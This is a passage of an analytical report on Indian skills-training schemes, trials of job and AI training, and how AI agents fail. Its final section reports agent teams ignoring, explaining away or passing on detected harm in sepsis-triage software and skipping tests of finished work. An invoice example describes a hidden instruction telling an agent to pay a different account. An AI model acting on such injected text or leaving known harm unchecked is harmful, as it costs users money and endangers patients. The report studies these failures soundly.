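The certificates were also concentrated in a few occupations, with ten accounting for about 40% of those from courses. The largest was "self-employed tailor", with 453,000 certificates and 233,000 recorded placements, a tenth of the scheme's total placements. The required proof of such a placement was a letter from the trainee. In information technology, nearly two-thirds of certificates were for data-entry operators. People now build AI agents to do work such as copying invoice details into a company's records, so a course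 can meet its certificate target and still prepare people for a shrinking occupation.

#### How far the records can be trusted

CAG found serious gaps in the database. In the second and third phases, the bank-account field was blank or filled with zeros or similar placeholders for 94.5% of the 9.6 million participants. Only 53 email addresses were listed for 4.4 million candidates. More than 6 million people had received certificates in batches with no valid trainer ID in the database.

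The auditors gave up on a survey after trying to contact 4,330 people who had earned certificates. More than a third of the emails bounced, and only 171 people replied. Of those replies, 131 came from a shared email address or from addresses that belonged to the training companies.

In Kerala, the auditors simply asked three employers about the 49 placements that two training companies had claimed with them. The employers confirmed only five and said they had not issued the appointment letters and pay slips for the others. The state government recovered ₹2.2 million and blacklisted the training companies.

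Under the scheme's rules, training companies received the last 20% of their payment only when people found jobs, which gave them a reason to invent placements as well as find real ones. The Kerala cases show that the official 41% rests partly on documents that nobody had compared with an employer's own records. They don't show that nine in ten placements across India were false, because the auditors picked a few claims from two companies, and such checks usually start where something already looks suspicious.

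The certificates for existing skills also had problems. One film company, Neelima Moving Pictures, certified 33,493 people as its own employees in 2020, in occupations such as actor, dancer and camera operator. Its LinkedIn page listed two to ten employees. The company had also used the same photographs as evidence for batches in different states.

#### The ministry's reply

The skills ministry said that many trainees were farmers, construction workers and other informal workers who were unlikely to have an email address. It had stopped requiring bank details because people had trouble supplying them, and it could instead pay trainees through their Aadhaar (national identity) numbers. This reasonably explains many of the blank fields, but not why the ministry set up no other way to contact people. By October 2024, more than a third of the certificate holders from the second and third phases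 had not received their ₹500 payment.

The ministry blamed the low placement rate on economic uncertainty after COVID-19. The pandemic may well explain part of the low rate in the third phase, which began in January 2021, but it can't explain the 17% rate in the first phase, several years before the pandemic. In July 2022, the ministry had told NSDC that the main reason for poor placement was choosing occupations without studying demand for them. That explanation is much more consistent with the large number of people trained as tailors and data-entry operators.

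According to the CAG (2025) summary, the ministry promised Aadhaar identity checks and a year of tracking after certification for the fourth phase, which began in 2023. When the auditors checked 945,000 new records in October 2024, over 270,000 had no email address and another 308,000 had an address that appeared more than once. The ministry has stopped treating placement as the final step of the scheme. Careers360 reported that a parliamentary committee had asked for the fourth phase's placement figures, calling them the "real barometer" of success.

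Even the simpler counts for this phase are hard to reconcile. The standing committee's figures from February 2025 show 3.15 million enrolments, with 47% certified. A later Careers360 article gives 2.73 million enrolments over three financial years, with 70% certified. Cumulative enrolment can't fall, so the two counts must cover different periods or use different definitions.

### NIELIT's schemes and FutureSkills Prime

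CAG's *Report No. 5 of 2026* (2026) contains the closest thing to an official review of NIELIT's training. It audited three of MeitY's training programmes for 2018–19 to 2022–23 and gives totals up to March 2024.

Two related schemes, ESDM I and II, trained people in electronics design and manufacturing. Intel agreed in 2014 to vet NIELIT's courses in these subjects, but it is unclear how many it vetted. NIELIT housed the unit that managed the schemes and also delivered some of the training, so it was partly supervising itself. Together the schemes trained 488,000 people, certified 340,000 and recorded jobs for 120,000, or 35% of those certified. The equivalent figure for PMKVY was 41%. The ESDM totals include every training partner, so they don't show how NIELIT's own centres performed.

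The identity records look cleaner than PMKVY's. Among 478,000 people in the database, CAG found 446 who shared a name and date of birth with another entry and had earned more than one certificate, which is fewer than one in a thousand. MeitY replied that the entries had different Aadhaar numbers and that some had different parents' names or photographs, so some of the entries may belong to different people. However, the auditors looked for different faults in the two audits, and a low number of duplicates does not rule out false placements.

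The schemes were weaker at following up on trainees after certification. Government rules require a year of tracking, but the schemes tracked people for only three months, according to a summary by CAG (2026). ThePrint's *4.8 lakh Indians trained, only 85,000 placed* (2026) reports that 43 courses with 6,256 students led to no placements. Since 2015, the guidelines had called for lining up jobs before training people, but the schemes began doing so only in July 2022.

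ThePrint's headline figure of 85,000 placements is wrong. The auditors' table records about 120,000, which is 25% of the people trained. ThePrint took 25% of the smaller number who had certificates.

#### FutureSkills Prime

The best comparison for the Intel courses is FutureSkills Prime, an online platform run by MeitY and NASSCOM that teaches AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and similar subjects. It began in December 2019. The audit gives these figures for March 2024, and the last column is calculated from them.

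| Type of course | Target | Enrolled | Certified | Certified per 100 enrolled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-depth, paid | 250,000 | 30,045 | 12,883 | 43 |
| In-depth, free | 50,000 | 343,593 | 24,120 | 7 |
| Foundation | 50,000 | 106,520 | 15,492 | 15 |
| Bridge | 50,000 | 43,660 | 3,661 | 8 |
| For government officials | 10,000 | 11,595 | 10,002 | 86 |
| For trainers | 2,000 | 2,370 | 2,041 | 86 |

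The free in-depth courses drew almost seven times as many people as planned, and about 7% of those people earned a certificate. The paid courses drew 12% of the planned number, but 43% earned one. Charging a fee may make people more determined to finish, but it also keeps out those who are merely curious, and it is unclear from the figures how much each effect contributes. If the NIELIT–Intel courses turn out to be free and follow the same pattern, 100,000 enrolments would lead to about 7,000 certificates.

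Officials and trainers did much better, with 86% certified. Centres run by NIELIT and by C-DAC, another MeitY institute, taught these courses. The result is encouraging for NIELIT, but officials sent by their offices have a stronger reason to finish a course than people who sign up online.

The audit has no placement figures for FutureSkills Prime, because the programme was meant to retrain people already working in IT. CAG did note that a lack of industry recognition for the certificates was affecting learners' motivation. This is surprising, because NASSCOM, the industry's association, represents the companies that would be expected to recognise them. If NASSCOM couldn't get employers to value a certificate, Intel's name on one may not be enough either.

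The Indian Institute of Public Administration (IIPA) gave a more favourable review of MeitY's training up to August 2025. Its *Impact Evaluation of Capacity Building and Skill Development Scheme* credits the ministry's scheme with training more than 6.5 million people and calls its continuation "an urgent national imperative". For FutureSkills Prime, it reports 2.37 million sign-ups and 1.47 million enrolments. It also gives a figure of 809,000, described in one place as unique learners and in another as people who completed a course. These learners had earned over 16 million badges, about 20 each, so a badge must represent a small piece of work.

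The main weakness of IIPA's evaluation is that it relied on MeitY's own documents, dashboards and spending records, which IIPA presents as a safeguard of objectivity. An evaluator using only a ministry's files would have counted all 49 of the placements claimed in Kerala. The evaluation is still useful for showing who takes part. It found that 84% of learners on FutureSkills Prime came from smaller cities and 41% were women, which suggests that free online courses reach people outside the big technology centres.

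By March 2026, PIB's figure for the platform had become 1.63 million "enrolled/trained", a label that does not separate people who enrolled from those who completed the training. The audit's table shows that two years earlier, fewer than half of those who had enrolled on the platform's courses had completed the training, and about one in eight had a certificate.

### What a placement rate can show

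A placement rate, the share of people recorded as having found a job, depends heavily on who is in the group. Business Standard's *House panel flags poor placements, under-utilisation of funds in PMKVY 3.0* gave a rate of 7.7% for the scheme's third phase, while the auditors calculated 13.5%. The number of people with jobs was nearly the same, at around 31,000 and 33,000, but the parliamentary panel divided it by about 400,000 certificate holders, and the auditors by the 245,000 who counted as having earned a certificate through a course.

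Whether a placement rate is based on people trained or people certified makes a similar difference. The rural development ministry's scheme, DDU-GKY, placed 65% of the people it trained, according to ThePrint's *65 pc of trained youth get placement under rural scheme* (2026). The other schemes' rates are comparable only if their placements are also divided by everyone they trained. In the table, SDYAD is MeitY's scheme for disadvantaged groups in poorer districts, and the PMKVY figures include only people who took courses.

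| Scheme | Trained | Recorded jobs | Share of trained | Share of certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDU-GKY | 1,838,000 | 1,194,000 | 65% | Not given |
| ESDM I | 108,438 | 36,859 | 34% | 45% |
| PMKVY, first three phases | 7,137,000 | 2,318,000 | 32% | 41% |
| ESDM II | 379,950 | 83,615 | 22% | 32% |
| SDYAD | 14,722 | 951 | 6% | 14% |

DDU-GKY's record suggests that a large Indian scheme can place most of its trainees, at least by the recorded placement rate. But the parliamentary panel that reported the rate also criticised the pay, and a job that someone leaves after two months because of low wages counts the same as one that lasts for years. Three months of tracking, as in the electronics schemes, is mostly too short to show how long jobs last. It also leaves out people who take half a year to find a good job, so a recorded rate can be too low as well as too high.

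A placement rate might be a poor measure of "Agentic AI for Everyone", because many of the learners may already have jobs. A better measure for an accounts clerk would be whether, six months later, they are using an agent at work that they set up themselves. NIELIT could find this out with a short survey if it collects working contact details at the start, which PMKVY mostly failed to do.

Even an accurate job placement rate doesn't show whether a course helped people find work. If 41 out of 100 graduates find work within a year, and 30 out of 100 similar people who didn't take the course also do, the course has helped 11 people. If 41 people in the second group find work, the course has helped nobody. A course with a low placement rate can still be effective. In a district with very few employers, a course that places 14 out of 100 people has done well if only four would have found work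 without it. Enrolment and placement records cover only people who took the course, so measuring its effect also requires data on similar people who didn't.

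## What controlled trials show about job training and AI training

A course can cost far more per job added than per placement, because some trainees would have found work without it. If a course costs ₹10,000 per person, and 40 of every 100 trainees find work when 35 would have done so anyway, the government spends ₹25,000 per placement but ₹200,000 per job added.

The 40 can be counted, but the 35 has to be estimated because nobody can observe what the trainees would have done without the course. People who never applied make a poor comparison. *Learning and Earning* (Maitra and Mani, 2014), a study of a tailoring course in Delhi, found that the women who applied were on average about two years younger and had slightly more schooling than eligible neighbours who didn't.

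A randomised trial solves this problem by using a lottery to decide which applicants get a place. Both groups wanted the course and differ only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later difference in employment to the course if it is too large to be luck. With 100 people in each group, a gap of five jobs could easily be luck. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of five percentage points. Most trials of job training are much smaller, so averages across many trials are more informative than any single result.

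### The average effect of job training

In 2017, World Bank economist David McKenzie reviewed 24 randomised trials of active labour market policies (ALMPs) in developing countries, covering vocational training, wage subsidies and help with looking for work. In his World Bank summary, *The Iron Law of ALMPs*, the median effect is two extra jobs for every 100 people offered a place. In 17 of the 22 trials that measured employment, the effect was not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it.

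The median trial also lost contact with 18% of its participants, a share nine times as large as the effect being measured. If people who took a course and didn't find work are less willing to answer the survey, the course will look more effective than it was.

These effects are averages over everyone offered a place, including those who dropped out. That is the right measure for a government deciding whether to fund a course, but free online courses tend to score low on it because few people finish them. On FutureSkills Prime, about 7% of people who enrolled in the free in-depth courses earned a certificate. Even if such a course got jobs for one in five of the people who finished, and did nothing for the others, it would add only 1.4 jobs per hundred enrolments.

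Vocational training alone did about as well as the other policies. In *Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries*, Carranza and McKenzie (2023) report that McKenzie's nine training trials produced an average of 2.3 extra jobs per hundred people, at a cost of $17,000 to $60,000 per extra job. They also report a newer analysis by Agarwal and Mani, which added 14 trials and found an average of four extra jobs per hundred, with a plausible range of two to six. The "iron law" of two in a hundred was therefore probably somewhat too pessimistic. Earnings rose by 8.2% on average.

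It still fits large government programmes quite well. Carranza and McKenzie looked at five that had trained at least 5,000 people in a year, in Türkiye, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire, Colombia and the Dominican Republic. The programmes led to two or fewer extra jobs per hundred people, except among women in Colombia. If PMKVY had a similar effect, the training would account for about two of the 32 jobs the scheme recorded for every hundred people trained.

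One would expect short courses to have small effects. A year of schooling typically raises earnings by around 10%, so three to six months of training should add a few percent. By the same crude arithmetic, a 20-hour course would add about 0.2%, assuming 1,000 hours in a school year. An hour spent on a scarce new skill could raise earnings far more than an average hour of school, but the skill will become less scarce if the government teaches it to 100,000 people.

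Trials can also overstate a programme's benefit to the country. If employers have a fixed number of openings, a trainee who gets one takes it from somebody else, possibly a member of the comparison group. The trial result then looks like a success, although total employment hasn't changed. This is a bigger concern for a national programme than for a small one, especially if all the trainees learn the same skills.

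Early results may also understate the effect of training. Carranza and McKenzie cite an analysis of studies, mostly from high-income countries, in which training added two jobs per hundred people in the first year and 6.6 jobs one to two years after the course. Some of the studies were not randomised.

### A tailoring course in Delhi

Maitra and Mani's trial is the most encouraging Indian evidence. Two charities, Pratham and SATYA, offered a six-month stitching and tailoring course to women in two poor areas of Delhi who were aged 18 to 39 and had at least five years of schooling. Classes took up to two hours a day, five days a week, or roughly 230 hours in total.

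The charities received 658 applications. Research assistants drew numbered slips from a box, assigning the first two applicants drawn to the course, the third to the comparison group, and so on. This put 442 women in the course and 216 in the comparison group. Participants paid a deposit of ₹50 a month, and those who stayed to the end got back ₹350, slightly more than they had paid in.

Six months after the course, women offered a place were six percentage points more likely to have work than women in the comparison group. They worked 2.5 more hours a week and earned 150% more per month. The effects were still there a year later. *Learning and earning* (Maitra and Mani, 2017), the later journal version, reports the same gains at six months.

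The 150% figure is based on a low average, which includes many women who earned little or nothing. An extra 2.5 hours a week can more than double that average without giving most of the women a living. The researchers had lost touch with about a quarter of the applicants by the final survey. They found no difference between the two groups in the share they could reach, which makes a serious distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

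The chance of being self-employed rose by four percentage points, so much of the extra work was probably sewing at home or in a small business. This suggests that a course can help people become self-employed, and that some of PMKVY's poorly documented placements of self-employed tailors could have been real.

This last point may apply to "Agentic AI for Everyone". A self-employed bookkeeper who learns to process invoices with an agent could take on more clients. But the Delhi women had perhaps ten times as many hours of teaching as a 20-hour course provides, and they practised on new sewing machines with an instructor in the room. Their main obstacles to finishing were distance, money and a lack of childcare. An online course removes the problem of distance and eases the problem of childcare, but learners lose the instructor.

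### Telling rural trainees about the jobs

*Can information about jobs improve the effectiveness of vocational training?* (Chakravorty, Arulampalam and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial inside DDU-GKY, the rural scheme with the 65% placement rate, in Bihar and Jharkhand, two of India's poorest states. The researchers randomly chose which of 86 classes, with 2,488 trainees in all, would get two extra sessions about the jobs on offer at the end of the training. Everyone in the trial received the training, so the trial doesn't measure the effect of the training itself.

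Staff who ran the scheme told the researchers that many trainees turned those jobs down, according to J-PAL's *Improving Youth Employment with Job Information during Vocational Training in India*. The training companies knew which jobs were likely, but the curriculum didn't include this information, and recruiters had an incentive to sign up as many people as possible. Most trainees expected higher pay than they would get.

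In the first session, within two weeks of the start, trainees saw a list of likely jobs with each job's employer, location and pay. About ten days before the end of classroom teaching, they saw a list of the actual openings. They could question the company's placement officers both times.

In classes without the sessions, 62% of trainees who took a placement were still in it five months after the training. The sessions raised this by 11 percentage points, but the evidence for the gain is only moderate because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing several outcomes. The effect was much clearer for men. The share of men who stayed rose from 39% to 67%, and this increase remained significant after the adjustment. Women were already more likely to stay, and the sessions made little difference to them.

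The gain was much smaller among everyone who started the training. Five months later, about 36% of trainees in the informed classes were in a placement job, compared with a third in the ordinary classes, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The sessions probably changed who took the jobs more than how many people ended up in one. Chakravorty and colleagues suggest that people the jobs didn't suit left earlier, which saved them and the employer some time.

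In the ordinary classes, only about half of the trainees who completed the course took a placement, well below the official national rate of 65%. Results from two poor states in one year can't disprove the national figure. However, an earlier study by Chakravorty and Bedi compared participants with non-participants two to six months after training and found no significant difference in employment. That study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed from the start, but its result is a reason not to treat the 65% as the scheme's effect.

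Banerjee and Chiplunkar ran a trial at a large Indian training firm where placement managers often knew little about which jobs their candidates wanted, and offered them interviews for jobs that didn't interest them. Telling the managers what candidates wanted improved the matches, and trainees who got a preferred job stayed longer.

Both ideas would cost little to copy. Before applicants enrol in the engineering course, NIELIT could show them ten real vacancies, with the employer, pay and required experience for each. If it can't find ten open to someone with only this certificate, applicants would benefit from knowing that too.

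### What the more effective programmes had in common

A trial in Uganda had one of the largest effects. The charity BRAC gave 697 young people six months of vocational training from providers chosen for their quality, in trades where employers wanted skilled workers. Over three years, the trainees were nine percentage points more likely to have work than the comparison group and earned 25% more. Another 283 people got apprenticeships in firms, but the benefits faded. The researchers attributed this to the apprentices having no certificate to show the next employer.

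The 25% gain was worth only $6.10 a month, and the training cost $470 per person, so the gain would have to last almost six and a half years to cover the cost. A programme in Côte d'Ivoire raised earnings by $16.20 a month at a cost of $2,045, which would take more than ten years to recover. A short online course has a large advantage because each additional learner costs very little. If it cost ₹500 per learner and added one job per hundred learners, each job would cost ₹50,000. But no trial described here tested whether such a short course can add even one job per hundred learners.

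Links with employers seem to help if the employers influence what the course teaches. In Colombia, private firms helped decide the content, and training included time on the job. Trainees were still 3.8 percentage points more likely to have formal jobs up to a decade later. Moving the teaching to private companies isn't enough by itself. Privately run courses in Türkiye did better than government courses at first, but the advantage disappeared within three years.

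Some trainees need help with more than skills. In Bangladesh, a month of garment-work training had much larger effects when trainees also got help moving to the cities where the factories were. The equivalent for a course on AI agents might be a laptop, paid access to a model or an introduction to a first client.

Certificates can be valuable when employers trust them. The IGC (2019), a research centre on economic growth in developing countries, found that programmes certifying job seekers' skills raised earnings by 10–30%. This is as large as the gain from many full training courses, and testing people costs less than teaching them. The result is the most promising one for NIELIT, which has long run exams, but the certificate would have to depend on a supervised test.

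In a review by Levy Yeyati et al., longer programmes tended to do better, as did those that paid participants, followed up with them individually and suited activities to them. Comparisons between programmes are weaker evidence than a lottery within one, because longer programmes, for example, may also have had more money or better staff.

Training can even do harm. In the Dominican Republic, it may have led people to expect too much and to look only for jobs in the field they had trained in, according to Carranza and McKenzie. A title like "Engineering Agentic AI Systems" could similarly lead a graduate to turn down ordinary software or office jobs and wait for one building agents.

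The NIELIT–Intel announcement clearly includes only one of these features, the involvement of a company. Intel may know what its customers need, but it would hire few of the graduates itself. NIELIT's separate agreements on internships and certification could add others if they are extended to these courses.

### Trials of AI tools

The largest workplace experiments with AI are of limited use for judging a course, because they randomly assigned access to the tool rather than training. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial in which half of 7,137 office workers received Microsoft's Copilot in their email, document and meeting software. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) covers 5,940 new customer-service employees at the Chinese company Alibaba. For four weeks, about half of them had an assistant that suggested replies to customers. The review *AI and jobs*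 (2025) describes the same basic design in experiments with consultants and web developers.

A company can use such results to decide whether to buy the software. NIELIT needs to compare people who have the software and have taken a course with people who have only the software. The economist Alex Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants in experiments often receive training along with the tool, so the measured benefit may be partly due to the training.

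A trial by Cruces and colleagues (2026) has this problem but is still relevant to a course "for Everyone". In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem. Some used an AI assistant and also completed a tutorial, while others worked without AI. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and half of one is a moderate difference. With AI, the gap shrank to 0.14 because the less educated gained more.

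Everyone then did a follow-up exercise without AI. Heavy users of the assistant had done well on the first task whether or not they had worked hard, but they did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also put in sustained effort. A clerk with little formal education might therefore gain a lot from using an agent at work and still be unable to spot its mistakes, so a course shouldn't rely on a finished project as proof of skill.

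### Trials of teaching people to use AI

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) separated the effect of training from the effect of access to AI in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group worked without AI, one had OpenAI's GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. On tasks suited to the model, both groups with AI did better than the group without it.

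The researchers also designed a task on which GPT-4 was likely to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received the training. The training may have made people more confident in the model without making them better at checking it. Current models are far more capable and might well solve that task. The result still matters for courses on agents, because a short introduction can easily spend all its time on getting an agent to work, without teaching people how to find out when it is wrong.

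Brief guidance also did little in an experiment by Franco and colleagues, reviewed in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 572 students ChatGPT, ChatGPT with short written guidance, or no AI. Neither group with ChatGPT learned more than the group without it. A page of advice is a much weaker intervention than a course, but some introductory lessons on prompting offer little more.

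*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an interactive tutorial called LLMimic, in which people learn how a language model works by playing the part of one. In a trial with 313 American adults, those who took the tutorial rated their own knowledge of AI about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the comparison group did. That is a clear difference, but people's opinion of their knowledge can rise faster than their ability, and the trial didn't test whether participants became better at any job.

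Different tests of the same training can also give different results. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on a robotics programme in the United States improved on the quizzes after each unit, but not significantly on two general tests of AI literacy. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the general tests could easily have missed a real improvement. The study also did not randomly assign people to the training. The difference in results is a good reason not to treat end-of-module quiz scores as proof that learners can use the material elsewhere.

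*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports more hopeful evidence of what training might achieve, from a trial at an American university. Over three days, 179 students, mostly in engineering, taught themselves about machine learning and language models. Those with ChatGPT learned more than those with traditional resources. The students who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the model, discarding poor ones and checking the rest. Grades and previous knowledge did not predict who would benefit.

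Anand and Idan conclude that companies should provide short training in these abilities. This is plausible, but the trial didn't randomly assign students to receive such training. Students who check answers carefully may be more patient, and a short lesson might not make others more patient. The trial did randomly give some beginners a map of the main concepts, which made their results less uneven. The introductory course could easily include something similar, such as a one-page diagram of how an agent's model, tools and approvals fit together.

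#### Educators who built their own chatbots

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a no-code course on agents, but it wasn't randomised. The researchers ran an online course in which 87 higher-education teachers learned about AI's abilities and limits, wrote instructions for their own chatbots, and tested them. The researchers then analysed more than 17,000 messages to see what the teachers had tested and how other people used the chatbots.

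As beginners, the educators specified what a bot should do more often than what it shouldn't. They used the prompt elements that the course had given them a template for, but rarely other strategies. They tested with ordinary questions and seldom revised a bot and tested it again. Their tests missed 74% of the eventual users' attempts to make a bot misbehave.

In the invoice example, such a learner would check that the agent can read a normal invoice for 40 chairs, but probably wouldn't test it with an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account. A chatbot that fails this kind of test gives a bad answer, whereas an agent with access to payments could lose money. The finding about templates suggests that a course could help by giving learners a template for testing as well, with spaces for a duplicate invoice, an unreadable one and a fraudulent one.

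Thirty-six of the bots, or 17%, reached end users, and fellow educators adopted 63. Xiao and colleagues therefore have evidence that people put the course to use, while NIELIT's public records contain no such evidence. Without a comparison group, though, we can't know how many of these educators would have built a chatbot anyway, and people who volunteer for such a course are probably keener than most.

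### What the research on students adds

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford University, 2026) is the most recent large review of AI in education. It drew on 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met its standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Those 52 studies are about students and teachers, many of them at universities, and none measured whether anyone found a job.

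Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it do the work, although neither use helped consistently. In one small trial, 24 Canadian students wrote a program with either ChatGPT or ordinary online resources. The beginners who used ChatGPT wrote better code but didn't understand it any better. In another, 22 programmers in the United States worked with either a coding assistant or a human partner, then alone a week later. Performance fell more among those who had used the assistant.

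Both trials are tiny, but they point to a difficulty for "Engineering Agentic AI Systems". A learner could submit a working project that a coding agent had built, without being able to explain why it fails on a blurred photograph. Assessors could check by breaking something in the project and asking the learner to find and fix the fault. They could reasonably let the learner use AI for this too, since an employer would. The test would then measure whether the learner can direct the repair and recognise when it has worked.

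Some course designs did better than others. An AI tutor on a mathematics platform for American pupils produced a significant gain on the practised material only when the pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. In Taiwan, 770 high-school students took a five-month Python course with the same AI tutor. Those whose exercises were adapted to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI than those given a fixed sequence. Both ideas are useful for NIELIT's online courses, where learners can otherwise click through to the end.

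Walker and colleagues also found that students often enjoyed learning with AI even when they learned no more, so high satisfaction scores from the new courses would be weak evidence of learning. They judged that guidance on using the tools "showed promise", but the results were mixed. For instance, adding prompts about learning strategies to a chatbot did not significantly improve how much 241 pupils in Germany learned.

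One of the trials with teachers is closer to office work. Secondary-school teachers in Türkiye received a general AI tool and mostly used it to generate teaching materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated, though nobody had told them about the AI, and the students of weaker teachers scored lower. Access to a capable tool evidently didn't lead the teachers to supervise its output carefully. Supervision is a large part of working with agents, and it would have to be taught and practised separately.

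### The missing trial

No known randomised trial, in India or elsewhere, has tested teaching people to build or supervise AI agents. *Making Workers AI Ready*, a trial of ways to get workers to adopt AI, was publicly registered in April 2026 but has no results yet.

NIELIT could run such a trial itself at little cost. If more people apply than the courses can take, a lottery would be a fair way to allocate places. If there is room for everyone, NIELIT could randomly assign half the applicants to start in January and half in July, then compare the two groups in June. Detecting a five-point effect on employment would require about 3,000 people, a small number for an Indian training programme.

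Measuring skill would require far fewer people. Assessors could give both groups the same agent and the same hundred invoices, including some with planted errors, and count how many wrong payments each person approved. About 65 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

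## How AI agents perform and fail in tests and at work

A person who runs agents has to notice failures that look like successes. For example, an agent that drafts a payment of ₹192,000 for chairs ordered at ₹180,000 still marks the invoice as done. The announced topics of the two courses are mostly about building agents, but studies and incidents from 2026 show fairly clearly which failures their graduates would also need to catch.

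### What agents can finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the agents used by OpenAI's own researchers complete delegated research tasks without human help. In October 2026, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Agents' success rates varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring the training of new models for problems, but 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A clerk whose agent reads invoices well therefore has little reason to assume it will also reconcile accounts well.

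OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better agents may not explain all of the rise in the success rate since March. A researcher who finds that agents are bad at one kind of task will probably stop delegating it, and the success rate will go up even if the agents are no better. This is fairly good news for a training course, because people can learn to choose what to delegate. In September, Kahn (2026) also reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human help.

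Agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher supervising that much work can't follow every step and has to decide which results to check. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop", meaning poor work produced in bulk.

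On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a single sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. The Rundown AI found these changes in the company's public revision history.

These researchers are expert users, and the median one used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, far beyond the budget of most Indian offices. An accounts clerk would have cheaper agents and easier tasks, and it is hard to guess which difference matters more.

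In an August 2026 test, AI agents still had difficulty with research that lacked a clearly defined goal, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The newsletter's writers, who are known for doubting that AI will advance explosively, acknowledge that this view could have influenced the study. They call the findings tentative and plan to test newer models.

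Any list of what agents can't do will date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled a November update from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A failure rate taught in a course would soon be wrong, so a course would do better to teach learners how to measure the rate for their own task. That requires testing, which neither course's announced contents mention.

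### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Both courses deal with systems of several agents, which can fail in ways that a single agent can't. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts observed failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. In the invoice example, a design failure would be giving no agent the job of checking that the chairs had arrived. Two agents would be misaligned if one passed on a total that included tax and the other assumed it didn't. A gap in checking would be sending the final payment to the manager without comparing it with the order.

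*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a task passes from one agent to a team. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager split the task into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers could not message each other. The researchers used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most set-ups about 30 times with each.

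In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 made-up patient records to learn from, and the researchers tested the software on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient.

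No software could meet both goals, because catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money, and teams gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, and five points or less for the two least capable.

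In a second task, the agents built software to recommend news articles, with one goal of avoiding misinformation and another of attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17, so better models don't always make worse teams. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from a good result on a different task.

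#### Why the teams did worse

The researchers had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis software on real data, found that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. When team members saw harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In their experiments, people were slower to help in an emergency when others were present.

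Across the five models, single agents' detection rate for sepsis was 24 points higher than that of teams. Accounting for testing, discovery and repair reduced the gap to four points, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that the lack of checking caused most of the gap. The evidence from the news task is weaker, because the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

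An agent that stays within its own part of the task is following instructions, which is usually what its owner wants. This causes problems when nobody has given any agent the job of looking at the whole task. The researchers tried several ways of assigning that job, and the table shows the average gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team.

| Set-up | Gain, in percentage points |
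| --- | --- |
| Team with a group chat | 13, possibly chance |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 |
| One agent alone | 24 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a specification | 32 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification seems to have made the programmers more cautious without making them test more, which may be why the two remedies worked best together.

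Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. This is probably the most useful result for a course, because adding a reviewing agent is an obvious step for a beginner and takes only one more block on a no-code platform. Learners can find out whether the reviewer helps by running the finished system on a few dozen cases.

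The experiments are limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and goals that can't both be met are a special case. The single agent's safer software also cost more to run, so a hospital might not have chosen it. But the hospital would surely have wanted to know that the goals conflicted, and an agent that never tests the finished software is unlikely to report this.

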